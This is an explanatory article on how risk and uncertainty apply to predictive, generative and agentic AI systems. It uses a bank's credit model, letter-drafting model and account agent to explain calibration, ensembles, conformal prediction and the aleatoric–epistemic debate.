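# Types of uncertainty in predictive, generative and agentic AI systems, and how risk assessment must adapt

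## What do risk and uncertainty mean, and what are the three kinds of system?

Using AI systems safely depends largely on estimating how often they will err, in what way and with what consequences. The methods come from two fields. Uncertainty quantification, a branch of statistics and machine learning, estimates numerically how far an output may be from the truth. Risk assessment, which draws heavily on nuclear engineering, insurance and banking, identifies what harm an error could cause and what would prevent it. Both fields developed around systems with narrow outputs, such as a valve that opens or sticks, or a credit model that produces one number per applicant. Companies now also use language models, which write open-ended text, and agents, which plan and carry out actions on other computer systems. An estimate that works well for a credit model can be badly misleading for an agent.

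### Risk and hazard

Engineers still use a definition of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, which breaks risk analysis into three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? Each way that things can go wrong is listed as a scenario s, with its probability p and its damage x. The risk is the whole list, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}.

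People often shorten this to "probability times consequence", which Kaplan and Garrick call misleading. Suppose a bank answers its customers' letters by machine. One letter in 100 quotes a wrong fee, which costs $20 to put right, and one in 100,000 leads to a payment to the wrong person, which costs $20,000. Multiplying probability by cost gives 20 cents a letter for both errors. But the first is a running cost that the bank can budget for, while the second is a rare, large loss that may also bring a lawsuit. Kaplan and Garrick preserve this difference by drawing a curve that gives, for every amount of damage, the probability of a loss at least that large. Here it would pass through roughly 1 in 100 at $20 and 1 in 100,000 at $20,000. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) reports that the European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of a harm's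 probability and its severity. This definition does not specify how to combine the two.

A person can be uncertain without being at risk, because risk requires a possible loss. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, an heir waiting to learn whether an estate is worth one million dollars or two is uncertain but hardly at risk.

A hazard is a condition or event that can lead to harm. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner. Kaplan and Garrick write this as risk = hazard ÷ safeguards, which is more a way of thinking about risk than a practical calculation. It implies that better safeguards can make a risk as small as we like but never zero. They also count awareness as a safeguard, since a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger than one who doesn't. The same applies to a bank clerk who knows that the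 machine tends to get fees wrong.

Disaster planners divide risk further, and Zanotti and colleagues apply the same scheme to AI. Besides the hazard, it includes exposure, meaning who and what the harm could reach, and vulnerability, meaning how badly it would hurt them. A recommender system on a large platform may do little harm to any one user and still be a serious risk because it reaches so many. At the bank, a letter with the wrong repayment date is a nuisance to a customer with savings but can be disastrous for one without.

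### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Suppose that a die may be loaded and nobody knows how often it lands on six. Somebody throws it 600 times and gets 150 sixes, so the best estimate of the rate is one in four. The standard error of this estimate, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.018, so the true rate very probably lies between 21% and 29%. After 60,000 throws with the same share of sixes, the plausible range would be less than one percentage point wide. But no number of past throws can show whether the next one will be a six, only that the chance is about one in four.

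Uncertainty about the bias of the die is epistemic, which means it comes from a lack of knowledge and more information can reduce it. Once the bias is known, the remaining uncertainty about the next throw is aleatoric. It comes from randomness or ambiguity in the thing itself, and by the usual definition nothing can reduce it. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) traces "aleatoric" to the Latin *alea*, a dice game. Most real decisions involve both kinds of uncertainty. The report gives the example of an attack detector that sometimes raises a false alarm. Engineers can test it until they know the rate of false alarms well, but whether one will sound on a given day remains random.

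A single probability doesn't always show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Someone who knows a die is loaded, but has no idea which way, would have to give a six a probability of one in six, the same as for a die known to be fair. Kaplan and Garrick separate the two cases by distinguishing frequency from probability. A frequency is the share of sixes in a long run of throws, which is a fact about the die. A probability is a degree of belief, and one can hold such beliefs about the frequency itself. The curve of belief over possible frequencies is a spike at one sixth for the fair die and a broad hump for the loaded one. The probability of a six on the next throw is the average frequency under the curve, so it can be the same for both dice.

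The width of the curve matters when there is time to act on it. If most of the uncertainty is epistemic, it may be worth postponing the decision to collect more evidence. If most of it is aleatoric, the remedy is to change the equipment or the bet, so the National Academies suggest switching to a more reliable detector. They also warn that new information can make people less certain by exposing a source of error that nobody had considered, a possibility that the phrase "reducible uncertainty" tends to obscure. For example, a gambler who learns halfway through a game that someone has been swapping the dice is less able to predict the rolls, despite knowing more. Researchers also dispute whether the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound outside games of chance.

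### Deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight was concerned with business decisions that, unlike throws of a die, cannot be repeated and do not have a known set of possible outcomes. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved the word "risk" for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes, either by calculation, as with a perfect die, or from records, as with fires in buildings. He reserved "uncertainty" for cases where they do not, usually because the situation is too nearly unique to group with others.

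The distinction between risk and uncertainty affects what a business can price. A champagne maker in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* loses a nearly constant share of bottles to bursting, so it treats the loss as a fixed cost and passes it on to customers. A bank can do much the same with loan defaults, but it has no comparable way to price a kind of failure that has never been recorded.

Knight's unmeasurable uncertainty is now called deep uncertainty, or Knightian uncertainty, so "risk" can be used in Kaplan and Garrick's broader sense. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, the research institute RAND applies the term when experts or the people affected do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, what probabilities to assign to its main variables, or how to value the possible results.

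Kaplan and Garrick would disagree that some uncertainties lie beyond probability. If a probability is a degree of belief, a shortage of data is a reason to use one. One objection is that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. They answer it by adding a last row, labelled "other", to the list of scenarios. They calculate its probability with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, using the evidence that no unlisted scenario has occurred so far.

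This works as mathematics, but how far the resulting number can be trusted depends on the record behind it. Decades of operation in steady conditions without a surprise are good evidence that surprises are rare, but after only six months with a new kind of software, the estimate will mostly repeat what the analyst assumed at the start. Zanotti and colleagues place general-purpose AI in the second situation because people can use it for purposes nobody designed it for. Anyone can foresee that somebody will try to get a code-writing model to produce malware, for example, but Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to put a probability on it before the model is in wide use.

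### Calibration

When a system states probabilities and the outcomes later become known, people can check its calibration, which is how closely its stated confidence matches the observed frequency. Suppose a credit model gives 1,000 applicants a 20% chance of default and the bank lends to all of them. If about 200 default, the model is calibrated at that level. If 350 do, it has underestimated their risk of default. A single default neither confirms nor refutes a 20% forecast, so checking calibration requires many similar cases with known outcomes.

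### One bank, three systems

A bank's customer service can use all three kinds of system, even for one customer who has applied for a loan and has just missed a card payment because of illness.

A predictive model maps a fixed kind of input to a number or a label. In the loan example, the input is an application reduced to the same fields for every applicant, such as income, existing debts and missed payments, and the output is a probability of default, say 8%. The model errs when this probability is wrong, which shows only across many loans. A single default may be consistent with a correct prediction, because about 8% of such borrowers should default. The bank's decision can also turn out badly, when it refuses someone who would have repaid or lends to someone who does not. The probability can lead to harm only through the bank's lending rule, which turns it into an approval, a refusal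 or a referral, and the loan officer who handles the referrals.

The customer then writes to ask when the bank will refund the late fee. A generative model, which produces open-ended output such as text, can draft the reply. Its input is whatever the customer wrote, and its output is a letter. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (Dobriban, 2025) defines such a model as a learned probability distribution from which an output can be drawn for any given input. A language model draws its output one token, or short group of letters, at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.

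Suppose the draft so far reads "We will refund the fee within", and the model gives "five" a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.3 and "two" 0.1. The software picks one at random with those odds, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next token. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. If ten customers send identical letters, about six will read "five days" in the reply, three "ten days" and one "two days". The replies may differ more after that, because each token depends on those before it.

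Operators can reduce this variation by lowering a setting called temperature (T). The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities in the example become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. At T = 0, the model always produces the most likely token. Dobriban points out that this makes the model deterministic but not necessarily correct. If the bank's real refund period is ten days, the model gets three letters in ten right at the original probabilities and none at temperature zero.

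A letter can be wrong in more ways than a number can. It may state a false fact, promise something the bank will not do, leave out what the customer needed, or be rude. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, observe that people judge many such outputs more by whether they are useful or fitting than by whether they are correct, so two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a letter contains an error. An employee who reads each draft before it goes out can catch errors before they cause harm. If the letter goes straight to the customer, only the customer is left to catch an error, and they may miss it because they wrote in without knowing the answer.

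Finally, the customer asks the bank to remove the fee and move the payment date, and an agent does it. An agent is a generative model that runs in a loop. It plans, uses a tool such as the bank's account software, receives the result and acts again. Its input is the request plus everything the tools return. Its output is the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of actions and observations, together with the final state of the account. Lou and colleagues stress that the path is not fixed at the start, because intermediate results redirect the plan. Suppose the customer has two cards and the agent changes the payment date on the wrong one. Each step is a valid banking operation, and every statement in the record may be true. The error is that the actions don't match what the customer wanted, and it may go unnoticed until the next payment fails.

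Whether that error causes harm depends on the safeguards the bank built in beforehand, such as limits on which actions the agent may take, a request for confirmation, or a way to reverse the change. In *Before giving AI agents power, bankers should ask questions*, Cao (2026) urges banks to determine how far to delegate, how much damage an error would do, and who can step in. The second is Kaplan and Garrick's question about damage, and the other two concern safeguards.

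Banks are already deciding what AI agents may do. The Canadian bank BMO is promoting card servicing by agents, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). Customers also bring their own agents. Major US banks have reported finding agents they never vetted inside accounts, often because customers shared their passwords, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026). Several of the largest banks now let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). This rule limits the damage an inaccurate agent can do, without making agents more accurate.

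Banking guidance also separates the three kinds of system, but the same language model can fill all three roles. If the bank feeds it loan applications and allows only the answers "repay" and "default", it is working as a predictive model, and Dobriban notes that such classification is formally a special case of generation. If the bank gives it a letter to answer, it is a generative model, and if the bank adds account software and a loop, it becomes the core of an agent. The three kinds are therefore not successive generations of technology, although Lou and colleagues describe agents as a qualitative departure from earlier AI, which is true of their behaviour. An agent may also call on the old credit model partway through a task, for instance before it raises a customer's card limit. The 8% that once went to a loan officer then goes straight into the agent's next action.

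## How is uncertainty measured in a predictive model?

When a credit model gives a borrower an 8% chance of default, the 8% is a measure of uncertainty. But it doesn't show whether another model trained on the same records would have given 3% or 30%, or whether borrowers with that score default 8% of the time. Statisticians answer the first question by comparing several models, and the second by comparing past forecasts with what happened. They can also use a model's past errors to put a margin around its next prediction, with a guaranteed error rate.

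### Entropy and its two parts

Entropy measures how evenly probability is spread over the possible outcomes. If a borrower defaults with probability p and otherwise repays, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. It peaks at 1 bit when p = 0.5, where the outcome is as open as a coin toss. It falls to 0.47 bits at 0.9 or 0.1, and to zero when the outcome is certain.

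High entropy may mean that borrowers like this one are unpredictable, or that the training data contained too few of them. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separated the two by considering many models that fit the data, rather than just one:

total entropy = expected entropy + mutual information

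H(y | x) = E[H(y | x, w)] + I(y; w | x)

Here x is the loan application, y is the outcome, and w is a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction across the plausible models. Expected entropy is the average of the models' individual entropies. It measures aleatoric uncertainty because fixing the weights removes doubt about which model is right. Mutual information is how far the entropy would fall, on average, if the right weights were known, so it measures epistemic uncertainty.

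Suppose two equally plausible models score one borrower. If both give a default probability of 0.5, the average is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the uncertainty is all aleatoric. If one model gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, the average and total stay the same, but each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits. So 0.47 bits of the uncertainty are aleatoric and the other 0.53 are epistemic.

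*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares this to consulting several doctors. They may all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, or they may confidently give contradictory ones. As with the fair and loaded dice, the average alone doesn't distinguish these cases. More records of similar borrowers should help only if the models contradict each other. If the models all give 0.5, a new field on the application form might still help, which is one reason researchers dispute the division.

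The same split applies to models that predict an amount, with variance in place of entropy. Suppose two models value a home at $290,000 and $310,000, each with a standard deviation of $10,000. The aleatoric part is the average of their variances, 100 million squared dollars. The epistemic part is the variance of the two valuations, also 100 million. The total is 200 million, or a standard deviation of about $14,000.

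Depeweg and colleagues tested whether separating epistemic from total uncertainty helps in deciding what data to collect. In one simulation, they drew 750 points in three clusters, with noise that varied by location. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between clusters, where the model would learn most from new data, while total uncertainty did not identify the gaps. They then used each measure to choose new data over 150 rounds on three small problems. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty produced clearly better models on two of the problems and about the same on the third.

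### Ensembles and dropout

A single neural network can't produce this split, because it gives only one probability per borrower. In theory, engineers could use Bayes' theorem to assign a probability to every possible setting of the network's weights, given the training data, and then average the predictions from all the settings, weighted by those probabilities. This calculation can't be done exactly for a modern network, so engineers approximate it with a handful of models.

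The most reliable approximation is a deep ensemble. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommends training about five networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights and a different data order, and averaging their probabilities. The networks tend to give similar answers where the records contain many similar borrowers, and their answers spread out where there are few, because they then depend more on the random start. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried giving each network its own random sample of the records, a common technique with other kinds of model, but this made the results worse; each network then sees only about 63% of the distinct records.

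Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation because it needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and running the same input through the network many times. Each pass switches off a different random selection of units, so the answers vary slightly. Their mean is the prediction, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is.

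"Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation" tested networks on carbon dioxide measurements from the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, extrapolating well beyond the training data. An ordinary network gave an absurd value with no indication of uncertainty. When dropout was left on during prediction, repeated runs still gave absurd values, but the values varied widely. The method did not improve the forecast, but the wide spread gave users a reason not to rely on it.

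The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) rates deep ensembles above dropout both for calibration and for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Networks trained from different starting points can reach quite different solutions, whereas the thinned-out versions of one network that dropout produces stay close to a single solution. Dropout therefore tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. Some of the ensemble's advantage comes from this extra computation, and the gap narrows once engineers calibrate the individual networks.

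Neither method guarantees that disagreement will appear where it should. All five networks may give the same wrong answer, as Rudner and Toner (2024) point out in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, and low disagreement then creates false confidence. The amount of disagreement also depends on technical settings, such as the learning rate, which engineers usually choose for other reasons. Heiss and colleagues therefore correct the raw split by fitting two constants to held-out data, one to scale the uncertainty within each model and one to scale the disagreement between models. On text classification tasks, an ensemble of five models corrected this way could outperform ensembles of up to 50 with only a single overall correction. This suggests that an uncorrected split is more useful for ranking cases than for measuring uncertainty exactly.

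### Scoring the forecasts

A bank can tell whether its models' probabilities are accurate only by checking them against outcomes, not by comparing the models with each other. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 loans, 80 default. A model gives 800 of the borrowers a 3% chance of default, and 24 of them default. It gives the other 200 a 28% chance, and 56 of them default, so both forecasts are exactly right. The table compares this model with one that gives every borrower an 8% chance, and with one that sorts borrowers in the same way but sets every probability ten percentage points too high.

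| Forecast | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% for everyone | 0 | 0.0736 | 0.50 |
| 3% or 28% | 0 | 0.0636 | 0.77 |
| 13% or 38% | 0.10 | 0.0736 | 0.77 |

Expected calibration error is calculated by grouping the forecasts into bins, finding the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. The flat forecast has an error of zero because 8% of the borrowers did default. It is perfectly calibrated but useless, since it doesn't help the bank distinguish between applicants. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) notes that the same is true of any constant forecast at the average outcome.

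The measured error also depends on how borrowers are grouped into bins. Suppose a bin contains two equal-sized groups of borrowers. One group has a forecast of 2% and defaults 6% of the time, while the other has a forecast of 8% and defaults 4% of the time. The average forecast and the default rate are both 5%, so the measured error is zero. If each group had its own bin, the measured error would be four percentage points.

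The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. If borrowers with a forecast of p default with frequency q, their average score is

q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

For a given q, this is lowest when p = q, so a forecaster does best by stating the true probability. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend training networks on one.

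Averaging over all the bins gives a formula that *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives in full:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between the forecast and the observed default rate in each bin, so despite its name a low value is good. Resolution is the average squared distance between each bin's default rate and the overall rate, so it is high when the model separates good borrowers from bad. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate, here 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.0736, and no model can change it. The flat forecast has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so it scores 0.0736. The accurate model has a resolution of 0.01, so it scores 0.0636. The model that is ten points too high has the same resolution, but its reliability error of 0.1² = 0.01 cancels the improvement. It scores the same as the flat forecast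 although it contains far more information, so a Brier score is hard to interpret without its three components.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation. Adding ten percentage points to every probability leaves the order unchanged, so both sorting models get 0.77. Ranking is enough for a bank that only wants to reject the riskiest fifth of applicants, but a bank that uses the probabilities to set interest rates would overcharge everybody if it used the inflated ones. Researchers also use AUROC to judge uncertainty estimates, by checking how often a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty than a right one.

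A model that ranks cases well but gives inaccurate probabilities is often easy to fix. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the networks of the time were becoming worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors, and that temperature scaling was often the best remedy. The same operation controls the randomness of a language model's output, but here engineers choose the temperature that best fits held-out outcomes. With two possible outcomes, temperature scaling doesn't change the ranking. A temperature of 2, for example, lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. Gillis and Trappenberg report that newer networks are often better calibrated before any scaling, and warn that temperature scaling corrects probabilities only for data similar to the data used to fit it.

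### Split conformal prediction

Calibration can be checked only after outcomes are known, and a good past record doesn't by itself guarantee anything about the next case. Conformal prediction offers a guarantee for a set of possible answers rather than a single probability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with the simplest version, split conformal prediction. For example, a bank with a model that values homes might want a price range that misses the true sale price no more than 10% of the time.

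1. The bank trains the model on some past sales and sets aside 99 others for calibration.
2. For each of the 99, it computes a score, which here is the absolute difference between the model's valuation and the actual price.
3. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th as its threshold. Say this is $25,000.
4. When the model values a new home at $300,000, the bank reports a range of $275,000 to $325,000.

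The proof works for any model and any distribution of house prices. If the 99 calibration homes and the new home are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order, the new home's unknown score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores (assuming no ties). The range contains the true price whenever the new score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. This happens when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90/100.

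In general, with n calibration cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. The "+ 1" accounts for the new case. A lower error rate requires more calibration cases, with at least nine needed for a rate of 10% and at least 999 for a rate of one in 1,000. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, and only a range that includes every possible price meets the guarantee.

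A poor model gets the same guarantee as a good one, but its ranges are wider because its errors are larger. If the score is the plain error, every home gets the same margin of $25,000, whether it is a standard apartment or a converted church. Dividing each error by an estimate of how hard that home is to value instead gives narrower ranges for standard apartments and wider ones for converted churches.

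### What the guarantee covers

The 90% is an average over all cases. If one home in five is unusual, ranges that contain the price for 95% of ordinary homes but only 70% of unusual ones still meet the guarantee, because 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. The owner of a converted church therefore can't infer that the range for that building has a 90% chance of containing its price. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) reviews proofs that no method can give a useful guarantee for each individual case without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

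Conformal prediction also works for labels, where the average can be even more misleading. A label's score can be one minus the probability the model gives it. Suppose the credit model gives each borrower a 3% or 28% chance of default, and eight of the 99 calibration borrowers defaulted. The other 91 repaid, so their scores are 0.03 or 0.28, and the 90th smallest score is 0.28. A new applicant's set therefore includes every label with a probability of at least 72%, which for all applicants is only "repay". The set is right for about 92% of them, which satisfies the guarantee, but it is wrong for every defaulter.

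The bank could instead calibrate each label separately, using 99 past defaulters to set the threshold for "default" and 99 borrowers who repaid to set the threshold for "repay". This guarantees 90% coverage within each group. But about 30% of the defaulters had a forecast of only 3%, so the threshold has to be loose enough to include them, and every applicant now gets the set "repay or default", which meets the guarantee but contains no information. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) observes that listing every label always achieves coverage, so users should check set size as well as coverage.

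The guarantee also averages over the choice of calibration cases. A bank that happens to draw 99 homes whose prices are easy to predict will set its threshold too low and miss more than 10% of later prices. Coverage varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for sets of 99 cases and 0.3 points for sets of 9,999.

The proof depends on exchangeability. The new case must not differ systematically from the old ones, although the cases don't have to be independent of one another. If house prices have dropped since the calibration sales, the proof no longer applies.

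### Why these methods suit a credit score

A credit model always outputs a probability of the same event, so forecasts from different models can be compared directly on a single scale. A large bank also makes thousands of similar loans a year, enough to fill the bins of a calibration test and to set a conformal threshold precisely. Nobody has to judge the outcomes, because within a set period a borrower either has or hasn't missed the payments that count as a default. The bank can therefore score last year's forecasts, a routine known as backtesting, and correct the model.

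These conditions are much harder to meet for an agent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that classical methods often assume independent cases drawn from one distribution, an assumption that generally fails when a system interacts with its environment over many steps. Even in lending, a bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so its calibration cases represent the people it lends to, not everyone who applies.

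## Is the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty sound?

A bank's uncertainty about the applicants it refused is hard to classify. It comes from a lack of knowledge, so it should be epistemic, yet making more loans to accepted applicants will not reduce it. Researchers disagree about whether such cases show a flaw in the division itself or only in how people define and measure the two kinds of uncertainty.

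Engineers debated this distinction before machine learning researchers adopted the terms. In *Aleatory or epistemic?*, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) call an uncertainty epistemic if the analyst sees a way to reduce it by gathering data or refining the model, and aleatoric if the analyst sees none. On this view, the label reflects what the analyst plans to do about the uncertainty, so two competent analysts can label the same uncertainty differently.

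Even the uncertainty about a coin toss can change from aleatoric to epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. Heiss and colleagues note that additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so a new field on a loan application form can reduce it in predictions of default. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

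Standard quantum mechanics is an exception. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that randomness is built into the theory, so a richer model would not remove it. This hardly matters for loans or letters, where "irreducible" nearly always means irreducible with the available model and information.

### Definitions that contradict each other

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought on what aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty mean, and shows with small examples that some of them give opposite answers.

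Suppose a model is estimating one borrower's probability of default, and after training only two equally plausible hypotheses remain, that the probability is 0 or that it is 1. One school measures epistemic uncertainty by how much the hypotheses disagree, using the mutual information from the entropy split. The average prediction is 0.5, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Under each hypothesis the outcome is certain, so the whole bit is epistemic, which is the maximum. Another school measures epistemic uncertainty by how many hypotheses are left. Training has eliminated every probability between 0 and 1, so by this measure epistemic uncertainty is almost zero.

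The conflict also occurs in the opposite direction. A learner that has seen no data, and finds every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible, has the greatest possible epistemic uncertainty when measured by the number of hypotheses. Its average prediction is again 0.5, but most of its hypotheses leave the outcome uncertain. Their average entropy is about 0.72 bits, so only 0.28 bits are left for disagreement. Measured by disagreement, this learner has little more than a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty of the learner that has narrowed its hypotheses to two. A third school looks at how close the borrower is to cases in the training data, so its answer in both examples would depend on that closeness.

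These measures serve different purposes. Disagreement helps a bank decide whether an investigation is worth paying for. The number of surviving hypotheses shows how far learning has progressed. Problems arise when researchers call both epistemic uncertainty and compare the results.

Aleatoric uncertainty has a similar problem, which Kirchhof and colleagues illustrate with a straight line fitted to curved data. Suppose 15% of a bank's youngest borrowers default, 3% of its middle-aged ones and 15% of its oldest, and the three groups are the same size. A model that can only fit a straight line to default rates by age will predict an 11% risk of default for everyone. Data on more loans will make the bank more certain of the 11% without moving the prediction closer to 3% or 15%.

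Researchers disagree about whether the error left by fitting a straight-line model to a curved pattern is irreducible, and therefore aleatoric. Some define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type would still have after unlimited data, which includes this error. Others count only the uncertainty that no model could remove, which excludes it, because a model that can fit curves would remove it. A bank that classifies the error as aleatoric may stop looking for a better model. The classification also changes the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, since many methods define that as the total minus the aleatoric part.

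In a conversation, the boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can move from one message to the next. If a customer asks when a fee will be refunded but doesn't say on which card, the chatbot can't tell from that message which card the customer means, but it can ask. Kirchhof and colleagues apply Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's reasoning to this case. The uncertainty is epistemic until the chatbot decides to stop asking, then aleatoric, then epistemic again if it finds another question to ask.

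### Estimates that rise and fall together

Even with agreed definitions, the usual formulas may fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods and tested each on the labelled photo collections ImageNet and CIFAR-10, using five random seeds per method. Twelve, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, produce a spread of predictions that the entropy formula can split into an aleatoric and an epistemic part.

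They then measured the rank correlation between the two parts, which is 1 if both put the photographs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for eleven of them on CIFAR-10. If a bank had scores like these and sent its most "epistemic" cases for further research, it would send nearly the same cases as if it had picked the most "aleatoric" ones.

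Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, so the models have had less chance to learn about them. Mucsányi and colleagues compared epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human labellers and estimated that this effect accounts for a correlation of 0.45 at most. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between two estimators, one that measured how far a photograph was from the training data and another that used the uncertainty of an ordinary network. They therefore attribute high correlations to the formulas rather than the photographs. But this pair is not a reliable remedy, because they had trained the distance measure on the type and severity of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage vanished when they made the corruption more severe.

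Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, saw the same coupling in an ensemble of five networks. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and then mixed in photographs of house numbers, which it had never seen. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was not systematically higher for the unfamiliar photographs than for the familiar ones, partly because the disagreement among five equally weighted models can't exceed log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, however strange the input. The researchers argue for a third category, domain uncertainty, which is doubt about whether an input belongs to the kind the model was trained on.

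Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the problem is more fundamental. A model with little data on some type of borrower also can't reliably estimate how unpredictable those borrowers are, so its aleatoric estimate is itself epistemically uncertain. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, but it is weaker evidence against the distinction itself, because two quantities can be different and still be hard to estimate separately. The split did help Depeweg and colleagues choose what data to collect, although their problems were much smaller than ImageNet.

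### Uncertainty that more of the same data cannot remove

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) challenges the definition rather than the estimates, using a construction that is easy to restate as a lending example. Suppose a bank has only ever lent to group A, whose members default at random half the time, and is now considering its first loan to someone in group B. Either everyone in group B defaults or nobody does. Both are equally plausible, and nothing about group A indicates which is true.

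The uncertainty about the new loan is 1 bit. Anyone who knew the truth about group B would have no uncertainty, so the aleatoric part is zero and the mutual information is the full bit. Another million loans to group A would leave the mutual information at 1 bit, but a single loan to group B would reduce it to zero.

Researchers commonly describe epistemic uncertainty both as the mutual information and as the part that disappears with more training data. Under the first description, all the uncertainty about group B is epistemic, but under the second it would all have to be aleatoric, even though the aleatoric part is zero. Young uses this contradiction to prove that no classification can satisfy both descriptions, and proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source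 would remove.

The result also holds for less extreme groups. If group B's default rate is either 10% or 90%, the epistemic part is 0.53 bits, and loans to group A don't reduce it. By Young's formula, ten trial loans to group B would bring it below 0.01 bits on average. If one ordinary loan in 1,000 goes to group B, ordinary lending will eventually reveal which rate is right too, but the bank will need about 1,000 loans before it learns much.

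One reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, including loans to group B. Young accepts that this rescues the definition if people say which data they mean. But in practice, Young argues, engineers assume more data of the same kind when they use the definition to decide where to collect data or to test whether an estimate shrinks as it should. They may not detect the problem with ensembles either. Young shows that under some kinds of training the networks' disagreement falls to zero while the real uncertainty remains, and that under others it reflects little more than the networks' random starting weights.

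### Starting from the decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the field uses these two words for too many things. For example, "aleatoric" can refer to several quantities that can all differ: the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, the uncertainty that would remain after training a model on unlimited data, or the average entropy of the models that are plausible given the current data.

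One proposal starts from the decision someone has to make and the loss that would follow from each outcome. It defines uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects, given their beliefs, from the best available choice. This expected loss is the variance when the task is to state a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is logarithmic. Two people with the same beliefs who face different decisions should therefore use different measures.

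Suppose a bank loses $5,000 when it lends to someone who defaults, and misses out on $500 when it refuses someone who would have repaid. For a borrower with an 8% chance of default, the expected loss is $400 from lending and $460 from refusing. The bank therefore lends, and its uncertainty is the $400 expected loss.

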